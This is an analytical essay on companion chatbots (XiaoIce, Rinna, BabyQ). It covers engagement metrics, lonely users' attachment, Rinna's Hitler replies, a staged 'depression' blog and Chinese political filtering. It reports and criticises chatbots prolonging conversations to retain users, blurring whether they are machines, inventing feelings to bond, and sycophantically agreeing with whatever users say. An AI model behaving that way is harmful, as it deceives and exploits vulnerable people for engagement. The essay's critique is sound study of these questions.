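The comparison with human conversations is the most striking, but it is also the least informative. It rests on the team's own user study, which the paper doesn't describe in any detail. Conversations between friends may also be short because they have served their purpose, such as agreeing where to meet. If XiaoIce's conversations are more than twice as long, that shows it holds people's attention, but doesn't show that it is better company.

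Tests of single components are more useful. Adding the topic manager raised Core Chat's CPS by 0.5 over a month. Adding the neural generator and sentences from lectures and news raised it by another 0.5 in two weeks. Image Commenting doubled CPS in conversations that contained images, which fits the rise in CPS from 7 to 19 when XiaoIce began to handle pictures and voice.

Empathetic computing, the module that gives the paper its title, made no significant difference to conversation turns per session (CPS). In a test on the social network Weibo, active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, which Zhou and colleagues credit to the module. They add that it kept average CPS at 23 by offsetting new task skills, which finish quickly and so lower the average. That is plausible, but it also means that the team kept its most emotional component because it attracted users, since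 it had not made conversations longer.

An average of 23 turns is not alarming in itself. At the pace of the longest recorded chat, about four turns a minute, it takes under six minutes. But averages hide the heavy users. If 99 sessions last 10 turns each and one lasts 1,310, the average is also 23. Zhou and colleagues don't publish the distribution, although they do list some extremes:

| Country | Longest text conversation | Turns |
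|---|---|---|
| China | 29 hours 33 minutes | 7,151 |
| United States | 23 hours 43 minutes | 2,791 |
| Japan | 17 hours 7 minutes | 2,418 |

A Chinese user exchanged messages with XiaoIce every 15 seconds, on average, for more than a day. XiaoIce's team checked that the user was a person and not a bot. Shum and colleagues cited such sessions to demonstrate XiaoIce's value to its users.

### Eight turns or forty

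Suppose a user named Wei tells XiaoIce one evening that he feels lonely. If XiaoIce suggests that he call Hao, a friend he has mentioned before, and helps him think about what to say, Wei might make the call and end the session after 8 turns. If XiaoIce instead replies that it feels lonely too and asks what is on his mind, Wei might keep chatting until midnight, for 40 turns. The second session would score five times as high on CPS (conversation turns per session).

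Zhou and colleagues answer this sort of objection by saying that they optimise for *expected* CPS over the long term, which makes the measure hard to game. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeating "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but its users will soon tire of it. Conversely, a skill that plays a song in two turns lowers CPS at first but builds trust that raises it later.

The long window does catch some tricks. If a gimmick gives Wei one session of 40 turns and then three bored sessions of 3, his average falls to about 12. But CPS is still a ratio,

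$$\text{CPS} = \frac{\text{total turns}}{\text{number of sessions}},$$

and it doesn't register how often he comes back. Here are four ways in which Wei's month might go:

| What happens | Sessions | Total turns | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce points him to Hao, and he comes back every day | 30 | 240 | 8 |
| XiaoIce points him to Hao, and he soon has less need of it | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| XiaoIce keeps him talking, and he comes back every night | 30 | 1,200 | 40 |
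| XiaoIce keeps him talking, and he gives up after three nights | 3 | 120 | 40 |

CPS is the same for the last two months, although Microsoft lost a user in one of them. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) draws a comparison with other information systems, where sessions per user indicate long-term engagement and turns per session indicate short-term engagement. By that convention, CPS measures short-term engagement, even when it is calculated from many months of data.

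The team's second measure, the number of active users, fills part of this gap. It would fall if the chatbot bored Wei or annoyed him into leaving, provided that "active" meant more than subscribed. But the month in which Wei needs XiaoIce less would also count as a loss. That month may be the best of the four for him, though it scores badly on both measures, and the month with 1,200 turns, which scores best on both, may be the worst.

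Or it may not be. Hao might be unkind or have moved away, and some people have nobody to call. For them, 40 turns of friendly conversation could be much better than an evening of silence. CPS gives the same score in either case. So the appeal to the long term answers the charge that XiaoIce pads out its conversations with gimmicks, but not the more serious charge that a chatbot can be very good at retaining users and bad for some of them.

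### The designers' own safeguards

In their discussion of ethics, Zhou and colleagues ask whether a user should remain in control if she is cutting herself off from the world by talking only to XiaoIce. Their principle is that users stay in control unless the system detects that they may harm themselves or others. If someone starts a long activity at two in the morning, XiaoIce can suggest going to bed. Each session also has a 30-minute timeout to force people to take short breaks during very long conversations.

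These measures deal with lost sleep, which a computer can detect from a clock, but isolation is harder to detect. Wei could talk to XiaoIce for 25 minutes every evening, go to bed at eleven and never see Hao again without triggering any of the safeguards in the paper. It is also unclear how the timeout fits with a 29-hour conversation. Perhaps the team introduced the timeout afterwards, or counted a conversation as continuous across the breaks.

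In their advice on expectations, XiaoIce's designers write that it "can never replace a human companion" and should be a "proxy" that helps users connect with other people, for instance through games for group chats. The 8-turn reply does this. Yet Zhou and colleagues report conversation-turns per session (CPS) for every generation of XiaoIce and no measure of whether it brought anyone closer to other people. Over four years, a team that runs weekly tests on CPS and none on users' connections with other people will get better at raising CPS.

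The designers also say that users must never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. XiaoIce follows this rule less strictly in their showcase, a series of chats with one man over two months. In the first session he asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it replies that he will find out if they chat more. When he presses, it accepts that it is a chatbot. Seven weeks later it tells him to go to sleep while it plays with its phone. When he writes that a woman has turned him down, it claims that someone turned it down that day too. By then, according to the paper, XiaoIce was his first choice when he needed someone to talk to. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success, and it did meet their stated goal of long-term emotional connection.

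In another of their examples, a woman at a station, worn out from waiting for a late train, says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. It suggests bed a moment later, but she chooses to keep talking. She talks about a man she loved and says she wants a boyfriend who understands her. More than 30 turns after her first good night, she says good night again and ends the conversation.

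### The people who stayed

In 2015, Digital Trends' *Microsoft's so-called 'girlfriend' chatbot woos Chinese users* cited a New York Times finding that people talked to XiaoIce more than 60 times a month. Some turned to it after a break-up or losing a job.

The fullest account, published by Sixth Tone in late 2020, is of a man from Hebei province whom it calls Ming Xuan. He has a disability that affects his walking, and his girlfriend had left him after meeting him in person. At 22, he was close to suicide when he wrote to XiaoIce. Five minutes later, XiaoIce replied with a voice message saying it would always be there. He went home to bed, and two years later he credited XiaoIce with saving his life.

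Ming's story is the best argument for a companion that always answers. A program that ended conversations quickly, or replied only with a telephone number, might have been worse for Ming. But one survivor's account doesn't show how XiaoIce's replies affect people in general, and people it failed in a crisis would be harder for a reporter to find.

Liu Taolei, who has brittle bone disease, began talking to XiaoIce at 16 and described it as his first love. They discussed poetry, politics and death night after night. Once, when he hadn't written as usual, XiaoIce messaged him, asking him to get in touch because it was "very worried". A friend might send the same message, but when a product sends it, it is also a reminder to return to the app, which a lonely teenager would find hard to see.

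Li defended XiaoIce by saying that it comforts people whom society neglects. "If our social environment were perfect, then Xiaoice wouldn't exist," he told Sixth Tone. He described its virtual partners as a "rebound", something to lean on while looking for a human partner. But one user, who called himself Orbiter, said that nobody else talked to him and hoped that XiaoIce would one day be able to hold his hand.

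Chen Jing, who studies digital humanities at Nanjing University, worried that this kind of attachment could become an addiction and leave vulnerable people open to exploitation. She pointed out that the company gains when people chat more because it can use the data from their conversations commercially. Li replied that the company kept personal details apart from chat histories and that no one could read the records of users' emotional states. His reply addresses the risk of leaks better than it addresses Chen's concern about the power people give a company when they confide in its product. Liu said that such problems meant nothing to lonely people like him.

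Shen Hong of Carnegie Mellon University raised the question of what XiaoIce should say to a man who has just been rejected and starts to express hatred of women. A reply that shares his feelings and keeps him talking could make his hatred worse. Li said that he did not want XiaoIce to be a "moral guardian" and that the company could only make sure the chatbot didn't offend people. But he accepted some responsibility for users' well-being, and said the company's software looked for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts and sent supportive messages in the days after a break-up.

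### "Dumber"

The same software also screened what XiaoIce could talk about. Microsoft confirmed in 2016 that it filtered "a range of topics", and it filtered much more after Tencent's removals of 2017 and 2019. Li told the podcast Story FM that his team had built "an enormous filter system", which kept XiaoIce away from certain subjects, especially sex and politics, and made it "dumber".

Long-standing users noticed, and many felt betrayed. Ming gave Sixth Tone a long list of complaints he had collected from a fan group. One user wrote that the company had used its users as tools to make XiaoIce clever, had made money from them, and should not now take her away.

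This is partly true. Most of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations, so its users had supplied much of the material that made it good company, but they had no say in what happened to it. Microsoft had spent years encouraging people to treat software as a companion, and people who did so experienced a content filter as a change in someone they loved. This harm followed from the design goal, and Microsoft could not have predicted it from CPS. When users are more attached to a product, a company does more harm by altering or withdrawing it, even for good reasons.

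### After Microsoft

By then XiaoIce no longer belonged to Microsoft, which had announced in July 2020 that it would turn the project into an independent business, with Harry Shum as chairman and Li as chief executive. Both had co-written the paper on XiaoIce's design. Shum had previously run Microsoft's AI and research division, as GeekWire noted. Microsoft kept a stake and licensed the technology to the new company, according to its announcement in Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020). Microsoft said it wanted to speed up local innovation. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported that the change would cut the staff by two thirds.

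In August 2020 the new company began letting users build their own virtual partner, choosing a name, sex, appearance and character. Melissa, a 26-year-old who had made a boyfriend this way, told Laurie Chen that therapy was expensive and might not work, while telling XiaoIce her troubles relieved a lot of pressure. The chat was free. The company's revenue, more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) by late 2020, came from selling the underlying technology to other businesses for uses such as car and phone assistants and financial analysis.

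In 2023 the company tried making digital copies of real people. It said it needed as little as three minutes of data to reproduce someone's voice, looks and personality, and it invited 300 people in China and Japan to take part. TechNode (2023) reported in May that the company hoped to have 100,000 clones by the end of the year if the first 300 proved controllable. TechNode also reported that the first batch, made by social media influencers, went live in June on an app called X Eva, where followers could have an "emotional interaction" with an influencer's clone.

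X Eva was China's most popular virtual companion service in mid-2024, according to Feng in *China’s AI giants cosy up to virtual companions*. By then Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent's publishing arm had released rivals built on the new large language models, and ByteDance's Maoxiang had become the third most downloaded companion app in China within about two months.

Li says that XiaoIce could have led this wave. He told Zhao that Shum stopped him from training large models in China in 2023, although the company had 100 million yuan in cash. Li's team in Japan trained models instead, on computing power borrowed from Microsoft, and he says that six of its models reached the top ten of a Japanese ranking by the end of the year. In 2024 he lost a struggle for control and left the company, which he says removed him while he was investigating corruption there. This is Li's side of a bitter dispute,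 but the company plainly did lose its early lead. Zhao writes that it fell back on its established business in digital employees and virtual humans.

Li returned at the end of 2025 with a new company, Nextie (明日新程). It had a staff of seven when Zhao visited in 2026, and on September 17 it opened a test version of an app called Xiaotuanzi (小团子). By then, the 2026 Measures had been in effect since July, and some companies had withdrawn their companion services, to loud protests from users, as Fortune (2026) reported.

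Nextie's plans differ from XiaoIce's. Li wants a group of AI characters with their own tempers, who may refuse a user's request or vote out another character, supposedly for the user's good. He now thinks that building a virtual boyfriend just to chat underuses the technology, and that emotional companionship should be part of a program that does other things. He also no longer favours counting daily users, because it ignores the cost of computing, and prefers to compare that cost with revenue. This measure would discourage a company from prolonging idle conversations with people who don't pay, but a chatbot that got Wei to ring Hao would still score no higher for it.

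## Rinna and the line between persona and malfunction

Rinna (りんな), XiaoIce's Japanese counterpart, had the persona of a schoolgirl. Microsoft launched it on the messaging service LINE on July 31, 2015, and put it on Twitter at the end of the year. Foreign media twice reported in 2016 that it had gone wrong, first in March, when it seemed to admire Hitler, and again in October, when it seemed suicidally depressed. The Hitler replies were a genuine fault, but the depression was almost certainly publicity for a television drama.

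### Why a schoolgirl

沢田 (2021), who moved from Microsoft to the company that took Rinna over, writes in *一般ユーザとの雑談会話のためのAIチャットボット* that Rinna's developers wanted people to enjoy long conversations with it and feel some empathy. Microsoft also hoped the technology would help companies promote their products on LINE, The Japan Times (2015) reported. Shum and colleagues give an example in which Rinna detects that a user is hungry. Instead of offering a coupon for cookies straight away, it chats for a few more turns and steers the user into asking for one.

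More than 300,000 people added Rinna as a friend on LINE in the first week. *りんな：女子高生人工知能* (Wu, Ito and colleagues, 2016), a paper by the Microsoft Japan team, reports that Rinna had 2.1 million friends by the end of 2015. Conversations averaged about 19 exchanges, the same as XiaoIce's at the time.

沢田 gives two reasons for making Rinna a schoolgirl. Schoolgirls in Japan start trends and invent slang, and they can chat with people of any generation. Users also expect a schoolgirl to use slang and talk strangely, so they are less bothered when a program's reply doesn't quite fit. The developers never showed Rinna's face, to remind people that the character wasn't real.

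The persona was therefore partly a way to hide errors, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell an error from a joke. It didn't hide all of them, though. Wu, Ito and colleagues report that the four questions users asked most often were all ways of writing "huh?"

### How Rinna chose a reply

In early 2016 Rinna answered ordinary messages in two ways, both based on message-reply pairs from the internet. One was a generator that worked like machine translation, with the message as the source text and the reply as its translation. The other was retrieval, XiaoIce's main method, with a ranking model to pick the stored reply.

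The ranker combined several measures, such as the length of the reply and the probability that its words "translate" those of the message. One measure came from a neural network that turned messages and replies into vectors (lists of numbers). Its training aimed at

$$\max\{\cos(q, r^+) - \cos(q, r^-)\},$$

where $q$ is a message, $r^+$ is the reply it really received and $r^-$ is a reply to some unrelated message. The cosine is high when two vectors point in similar directions. The network thus learned to place a message close to its own reply and far from the wrong one.

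Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2018 that XiaoIce's ranker learned from human ratings that favoured replies likely to keep a conversation going. The measures listed for Rinna in 2016 concern only whether a reply fits the message. If someone on the internet had once answered a request for praise with "I love him", that reply would count as a good fit regardless of whom "him" referred to.

Other functions were more tightly scripted. Rinna could play word games, count sheep or pretend to be an actress. To give advice about love, it asked a series of questions, such as whether the other person laughed at whatever the user talked about. A classifier scored each answer from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), and a second model rechecked answers that scored close to 0.5. In a test on 200 answers, the system classified 89 percent correctly. Around Christmas 2015, people used the love-advice function hundreds of thousands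 of times a day.

### March 2016: questions about Hitler

The Hitler story began with Kotaku's *Meanwhile in Japan, Microsoft's A.I. Chatbot Has Become an Otaku*, published on March 25, 2016, just after Tay's remarks about Hitler made news in Japan. Kotaku noted that Twitter users had apparently started asking Rinna about Hitler only in the previous 24 hours. Before that, they had mostly talked to it about anime.

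Several of the answers were nonsense, including one involving green onions. Rinna answered "Heil Hitler" with "Heil Brocken", which Kotaku took for a reference to a character in the manga *Kinnikuman*. But when a user wrote "Praise Hitler", Rinna answered that it loved Hitler, and when others asked whether it respected him or thought he was a god, it agreed. When somebody then asked, "You hate Hitler?", it replied, "I hate Hitler as well."

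That last exchange is the most informative, because a program that had learned to admire Hitler would not stop so easily. Rinna was agreeing with whatever the user suggested, which Dinan and colleagues would later call the "yea-sayer" effect. Five years later, 沢田 still listed a version of this as an unsolved problem, writing that a chatbot may say it likes something in one reply and dislikes it in a later one.

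The reply was still a fault, because Microsoft probably did not want a schoolgirl character to call Hitler lovable, and anyone who saw only that reply would find it offensive, however little it meant. A list of blocked subjects would have caught these exchanges because they contained Hitler's name, but it would not have changed Rinna's tendency to agree.

Some foreign commentators concluded that Japanese users were nicer. Language Log's *AI for youth* (2016) asked why Chinese and Japanese users "never thought much of messing around" with Microsoft's chatbots, when English speakers had quickly corrupted theirs. SoraNews24 (2016) similarly contrasted Tay the troll with Rinna, which complained about hay fever and constantly talked about anime.

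Microsoft Japan's own figures, however, show that plenty of people in Japan were rude to Rinna. Wu, Ito and colleagues ranked the phrases that users typed most often, measuring each against the most common, うん ("yeah"). For every 100 times users typed "yeah", they told Rinna to die about 56 times, counting both spellings, しね and 死ね, and typed the word for "like" or "love" only 21 times. Two crude words for genitals also made the top 30. Most users still seem to have been friendly, since the team's sentiment analysis found about three positive users for every negative one.

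The source of Rinna's language better explains why this abuse did less damage. SoraNews24 wrote that Rinna had become an anime fan by learning from the people it talked to, but Wu, Ito and colleagues state that all its language came from public websites. If they are right, a user could provoke a bad reply but could not easily teach Rinna a new one. The team treated "die" as a sign that users were dissatisfied, and named improving satisfaction as its next challenge.

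### October 2016: the blog

On October 3, 2016, a blog in Rinna's name announced that Rinna would act in *Yo nimo Kimyō na Monogatari* (*Tales of the Unusual*), a long-running series of eerie television dramas, on October 8. The early posts were cheerful and described Rinna getting every scene right on the first take. A later post said that this was all a lie, that Rinna had failed again and again, and that nobody had helped or noticed. The blog ended with "I want to disappear".

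The strongest evidence that this was planned is that Fuji TV, which broadcast the series, ran the blog. Before the broadcast, Sherman (2016) reported in *Microsoft Japan's AI Girl Rinna Appears in Live-Action TV Special*, written for Anime News Network, that the channel had launched it as Rinna's official "actress debut" blog. Sherman also told readers that Rinna "might have a few surprises in store" if they scrolled down the page. Rinna's segment was titled "Friends Forever", and the blog's last complaint was that Rinna didn't have a single real friend.

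Foreign outlets had much of this information and used it very differently. *Microsoft's Japanese schoolgirl AI has fallen into a deep, creepy depression*, by Chiel, is a careful article with an alarming headline. Chiel knew that the blog was part of the lead-up to the drama, noticed that Rinna was still chatting happily on Twitter, and bet that the writer was "someone distinctly human". He asked Microsoft Japan who had written the posts, but the article doesn't include an answer.

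Brown, in *Microsoft Japan's A.I. Teenage Chatbot Grows Depressed* for Inverse, also knew about the drama. Brown said the posts could be "a marketing trick", but also that Microsoft had given Rinna the blog. The article grouped the posts with the Hitler replies as unexpected behaviour. Resonate's *Microsoft Japan’s A.I. teenage chatbot Rinna has fallen into deep, suicidal depression* (2016) called the episode "most likely a publicity stunt" only in its last sentence.

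Next Nature (2016), which credited Inverse, retold the story without the earlier doubts. It described one mental breakdown in which Rinna's blog posts turned from cheerful remarks to depression and "a dark adoration for Adolf Hitler", but the Hitler replies had appeared on Twitter six months before the blog existed. Next Nature also wrote that Microsoft had managed to repair Rinna, which was now happily announcing a television role. That announcement was the blog's first post and came before the depressed ones.

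Chiel, Brown and Resonate all relied on the same English translation, by RocketNews, so their three reports of a depressed chatbot describe one set of posts. Even the gradual decline may be partly an effect of retelling. Brown dated the last post to Wednesday, two days after the launch, but Chiel described a page that filled with dark text and reloaded as the reader scrolled. A reply engine doesn't change a website's design, so somebody had built that effect on purpose.

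It is unclear who wrote the words. Fuji TV's writers or Microsoft's staff most likely did, possibly using some of Rinna's own output. Either way, people chose to publish the words on a set date to advertise a programme.

### Telling a script from a fault

The two episodes differ in ways that an outsider could have checked in 2016. The replies about Hitler were responses to particular messages, and they changed when the question changed. The blog posts told a story with a plot twist and weren't replies to anyone. They also appeared on only one channel, while the same character was cheerful elsewhere.

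If Rinna had instead begun telling people on LINE that it wanted to disappear, in reply to remarks about lunch and with no drama to promote that week, it would have looked like a fault. Even then, a developer might have changed the persona without telling anyone. An investigator would need the company's records to tell whether a line came from a script, the store of replies or the generator, because screenshots and translations can't show its source.

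A scripted line may also do harm. The blog blamed Rinna's LINE friends, its Twitter friends and "you, who're reading this right now" for failing to notice its sadness. Most readers took this as a ghost story, but a lonely teenager who had been telling Rinna about a bad week could have taken it as a reproach. The people who commissioned the stunt would then have been more clearly responsible than anyone was for the Hitler replies. No report from that week mentions a user who was hurt, but the foreign press was asking whether Rinna was all right. It would have been more useful to ask how the stunt affected its users.

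### Graduation and the company rinna

Microsoft kept giving Rinna public roles. Microsoft (2018) presented a trial smartphone app that used image recognition to let Rinna respond emotionally to what it saw through the camera. In March 2019 Rinna "graduated" from high school, which 沢田 explains as a way to present technical improvements as the character growing up. On April 1 it signed a recording contract with Avex, a Japanese music company, and released a cover of a song by the band Bacho. Avex put Rinna's users at 7.8 million in May 2019. Microsoft claimed elsewhere that Rinna had spoken with a quarter of Japan's population, which would be over 30 million people, so it must have used a much looser measure.

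In 2020 the development team left Microsoft and became the company rinna Co. By then its methods had changed a good deal. The first neural generators used only the latest message, so conversations could change direction abruptly. The team's "empathy model" sorted messages into five types: topic proposals, questions, agreement, simple acknowledgements, and greetings and similar messages. It predicted which type should come next, then wrote a reply of that type.

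Pretrained language models replaced the earlier approach. The company first trained a model on a very large collection of conversations with many kinds of speaker, then trained it further on text in one character's voice. A few hundred to a few thousand examples were enough to reproduce a manner of speaking, and the model could now use several previous turns of the conversation. Rinna became one of many characters that the company could build on the same base model. The company also released an app, キャラる, that let people make their own characters without writing code.

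It also published a Japanese version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for anyone to use, then released larger Japanese models, many adapted from American and Chinese ones. These are probably the Japanese models that Li Di, who led XiaoIce, has said his team trained in 2023. They are the most lasting part of the project, and developers can use them without the schoolgirl persona.

### Guidance before prohibition

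No Japanese regulator is known to have acted against Rinna over either episode, and some public bodies chose to use it. In September 2018 five local governments and a tourism association joined a project in which Rinna promoted their regions through a game, according to 日本マイクロソフト's *AI「りんな」による地方応援プロジェクトを自治体と開始* (2018). Microsoft Japan said it might later analyse users' behaviour to find people with a hidden interest in a region and encourage them to visit.

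Japan's early AI rules came from the profession. In June 2016 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence was answering comments on a draft code of ethics for researchers rather than products. The government has since mostly issued guidance. In June 2023 Japan's data protection regulator warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal information without consent, but did not fine it. In April 2024 two ministries published voluntary guidelines for businesses that develop or use AI.

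The AI promotion law, which the Diet passed in May 2025, continues this approach. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can study cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and respond with guidance and advice. The law sets no fines and does not let the government take a chatbot off the market. Other laws still apply to chatbots, including those on personal data, defamation and obscenity.

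Neither Rinna episode involved an identifiable victim or a leak of private data, so it is hard to say what a stricter regulator would have punished. The episodes therefore do not show that this light approach works.

Companies set and enforce many of the rules for recent companion apps. In August 2026 the start-up SpiralAI released RyzaChat, a chatbot based on the video game character Ryza. *「ライザAI」、配信開始2日で不正利用を警告 生成AIによる“偽画像”拡散も* (梅林, 2026) reports that two days later the company warned users it had found breaches of its terms. Fake images made with generative AI were also spreading. Anyone checking what a chatbot did in 2026 therefore has to allow for forgery, as well as the scripts and loose retelling that confused the reporting on Rinna.

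Another company has made restraint a selling point. AIREN (2026) announced the full release of its companion service on November 8, promising a design that does not make users dependent. Its characters never mention prices or the time remaining, never urge a user to stay, and end each conversation with "see you". Users can inspect and delete what a character remembers about them.

This is a better rule than the one XiaoIce followed when it told a tired woman at a station that it wasn't sleepy yet. But it comes from a press release, and AIREN gives no figures on how people use the service. The company also sells extra video meetings in ten-minute blocks and encourages customers to think of a character as a member of the household. Subscribers get unlimited text chat, so someone could write to a character all night even if it never asks them to stay.

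## Political speech: the removal of BabyQ and XiaoIce from QQ

In August 2017, Tencent removed the chatbots BabyQ and XiaoIce from its Chinese messaging service QQ after users posted screenshots in which BabyQ insulted the Communist Party and XiaoIce said it dreamed of moving to America. Rinna, by contrast, had stayed online after telling people that it loved Hitler. Nobody has documented a government order to remove BabyQ and XiaoIce.

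### The first days of August 2017

Tencent had added both chatbots to QQ that March. BabyQ looked like a penguin and XiaoIce like a little girl, and they chatted about the weather, horoscopes and whether they had eaten. In April the official China News Service wrote that the chatbots were very popular but "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack", according to the BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017).

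Turing Robot, a Beijing company, developed BabyQ. *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue*, a Financial Times story reprinted by BusinessLIVE, reports that in late July the company was still boasting that its open design had attracted 600,000 outside developers, "even more than Facebook".

Screenshots of conversations with the two chatbots then spread. In one, a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party!" and BabyQ asked whether such a corrupt and useless political system could live long. In another, someone asked BabyQ whether it loved the Party, and it answered "No". When asked about its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, XiaoIce replied that its dream was to go to America.

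By Wednesday, August 2, BabyQ had disappeared from QQ. XiaoIce was still available, and avoided a question about patriotism by saying it was having its period and wanted to rest. A day later, XiaoIce was gone too, with a notice that the service was "under maintenance". *Naughty chatbots and China's smoke-filled room* (Goldkorn, 2017) cited a report by the Chinese portal Sina that both chatbots were suspended for an unknown period.

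Tencent told Reuters that "independent third party companies" provided the service and that both chatbots were offline for adjustments, but it would not say why (*Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*, 2017). "Third party" fits XiaoIce better than BabyQ, which Turing Robot had developed jointly with Tencent, according to This Week in Asia's *My China Dream is moving to the United States*. Turing Robot said it didn't know about the removal.

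### What reporters saw for themselves

The most quoted replies have the weakest evidence behind them.

| Reply | Chatbot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Party is a "corrupt and useless political system" | BabyQ on QQ | A screenshot that Reuters could not verify |
| "No" (does it love the Party?) | BabyQ on QQ | Users' posts; BusinessLIVE attributes the same answer to a test bot on Turing Robot's website |
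| "My China dream is to go to America" | XiaoIce on QQ | A screenshot; Radio Free Asia attributes the line to BabyQ |
| "Can we talk about something else?" (does it like the Party?) | Tutu, a bot on Turing Robot's website | This Week in Asia's own test, August 3 |
| "How about we change the topic" (does it like the Party?) | BabyQ on Turing Robot's website | Reuters' own test, August 4 |
| "What are your dark intentions?" (about Taiwan) | XiaoIce on WeChat | Reuters' own test, August 4 |

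Reporters therefore confirmed the evasions but not the insult, which appears in several English versions that are probably translations of one Chinese sentence. The screenshots could be fake, and the people who posted them may have tried many questions before getting an answer worth posting. Still, Tencent doesn't seem to have called any of the screenshots forgeries, and the same developer's test bot also answered "No", which makes BabyQ's "No" easy to believe.

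The evidence that the government ordered the removal is weaker. This Week in Asia could not establish whether Tencent had acted on an order or censored itself, and the CAC, China's main internet regulator, did not answer Reuters' questions. Radio Free Asia mentioned online reports that the internet police had called BabyQ's programmers in to "drink tea", a euphemism for questioning, but did not confirm them.

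Tencent may have received an order that was never made public, but it hardly needed one, because the authorities were tightening internet controls before a Party congress that autumn. Qiao Mu, a former media professor in Beijing, told This Week in Asia that companies "don't want to get into trouble" and that he saw no reason why chatbots would be exempt from the censorship applied to everything else online.

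### The removal from WeChat in 2014

Politics is a less convincing explanation for Tencent's first removal of XiaoIce, from WeChat in June 2014. Tencent alleged that the chatbot had joined group chats uninvited and that Microsoft had created spam accounts in bulk. Both complaints concerned conduct on the platform rather than opinions.

Global Times' *Microsoft,Tencent in chatbot spat* (2014) reports that Tencent also cited privacy, saying it had acted after many questions from users who feared their chats would leak. Microsoft replied that its privacy protection was stricter than WeChat's and that XiaoIce drew on public search results, not chat records. It blamed the scare on fake XiaoIce accounts and paid commenters defaming the chatbot.

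Some outside analysts suspected commercial rivalry. Jia Jinghua told Global Times that Tencent would go to any length to protect its market position, and Zhang Yi of iiMedia Research thought Tencent saw XiaoIce's sudden popularity as a threat. Li Yi, a third commentator, pointed instead to the dispute between China and the United States over cyber espionage, which was already hurting Microsoft's business with the Chinese government.

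The spam charge has the strongest support, because Microsoft had created accounts in bulk that looked like those of ordinary users. The privacy worry was also reasonable, since a bot in a group chat may receive messages from people who never chose to talk to it. Rivalry is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is analysts' guesses, and Tencent was offering XiaoIce to QQ users three years later. Microsoft had announced XiaoIce's return by August 2014, according to CodeGuru's *Microsoft’s Announces the Return of Xiaobing Chatbot* (2014).

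### How a chatbot comes to insult the Party

Some people treated the chatbots' 2017 replies as opinions. Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur, told Radio Free Asia that a program that talked with a million people would probably arrive at something close to the universal values of freedom, the rule of law and democracy. A former Tencent employee argued that the developers had built the app with such values in mind.

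Retrieval provides a simpler explanation. If someone on a forum once asked "What's your China dream?" and someone else answered "Emigrating to America," a chatbot that had stored the exchange could give the same answer to a QQ user who asked the same question. Such a chatbot ranks replies by how well they fit the message, not by whether they are true or whether the company would want to publish them. Its stored replies might well also include "I can't stand Americans" as the answer to a different question.

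A joke that is ordinary sarcasm from an anonymous forum poster looks like a statement by the product, and perhaps by Tencent, when a chatbot presented as a cartoon girl repeats it on one of China's largest messaging services.

XiaoIce also reused replies from past conversations, so the America line may have come from one of its users. It is unclear from the 2017 reports whether BabyQ retrieved or generated its replies, but a generator trained on the same kind of text could produce the same remarks. One Beijing developer told This Week in Asia that whatever a chatbot says "reflects what we truly think", which is roughly true if "we" means some of the people who post on the Chinese internet.

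### Filters and changes of subject

Developers can suppress such replies with a list of sensitive words. The program checks each message against the list before it looks for an answer. If it finds a match, it sends a prepared reply instead. It can also discard a reply it has chosen if that reply contains a listed word.

Turing Robot's blocklist had more than 100,000 entries on politics, violence and sex. A company representative told This Week in Asia that Turing had blocked political questions from the start because of unspecified "concerns", and that no official had asked it to. If it did block them from the start, it is odd that a plain question about the Communist Party got through. The version on QQ may have used a different list, or none.

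XiaoIce already filtered political topics, including Donald Trump, before it appeared on QQ. CNN's *Microsoft’s Chinese chatbot won’t talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (November 2016) reported that when asked about the Dalai Lama, it replied, "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" According to Lui's *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (2016), it answered a message containing the words "topple the Communist Party" with "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab."

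The America line shows why a list of forbidden words lets some answers through. "What is your China dream?" contains no forbidden word, and a Chinese company can hardly ban the president's own slogan. QQ had over 800 million users, so even a low failure rate mattered. If a million of them each asked one political question and the filter missed one answer in 10,000, users would see 100 unfiltered answers, and a single screenshot can cause trouble.

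A longer list catches more of these but also blocks harmless questions. When Reuters asked XiaoIce on WeChat for China's population, it replied, "The nation I most most most deeply love." The word "China" probably triggered a stock answer. When Business Insider asked XiaoIce whether it was patriotic, it replied, "$_$!"

XiaoIce's teenage persona helped to disguise its political filter. The chatbot told Reuters that it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics, a coy reply that suited the persona. Its designers already used playful stock lines when it had no good answer, so users could not easily tell whether a subject was forbidden or the program just lacked a reply.

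Wang Qingrui, an internet analyst, thought the restrictions would push Chinese developers to build better chatbots, because their chatbots had to learn the rules as well as the language. Qiao doubted that anyone would want a companion that repeated the People's Daily. XiaoIce's long-standing users complained that filtering had made it duller, which seems to support Qiao's view.

### From caution to law

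Chinese platforms were already responsible for what appeared on them. Ng (2015), in *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, tracked more than 36,000 posts on WeChat's public accounts over ten months and found sensitive keywords more often in those that disappeared. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the legal basis for filtering AI systems to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and a set of content rules from 2020. But in 2017 no rule specifically covered text composed by a company's own program, so Tencent and Turing Robot had to guess how cautious to be.

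The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, ended much of that guesswork. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) sets out the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before release. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

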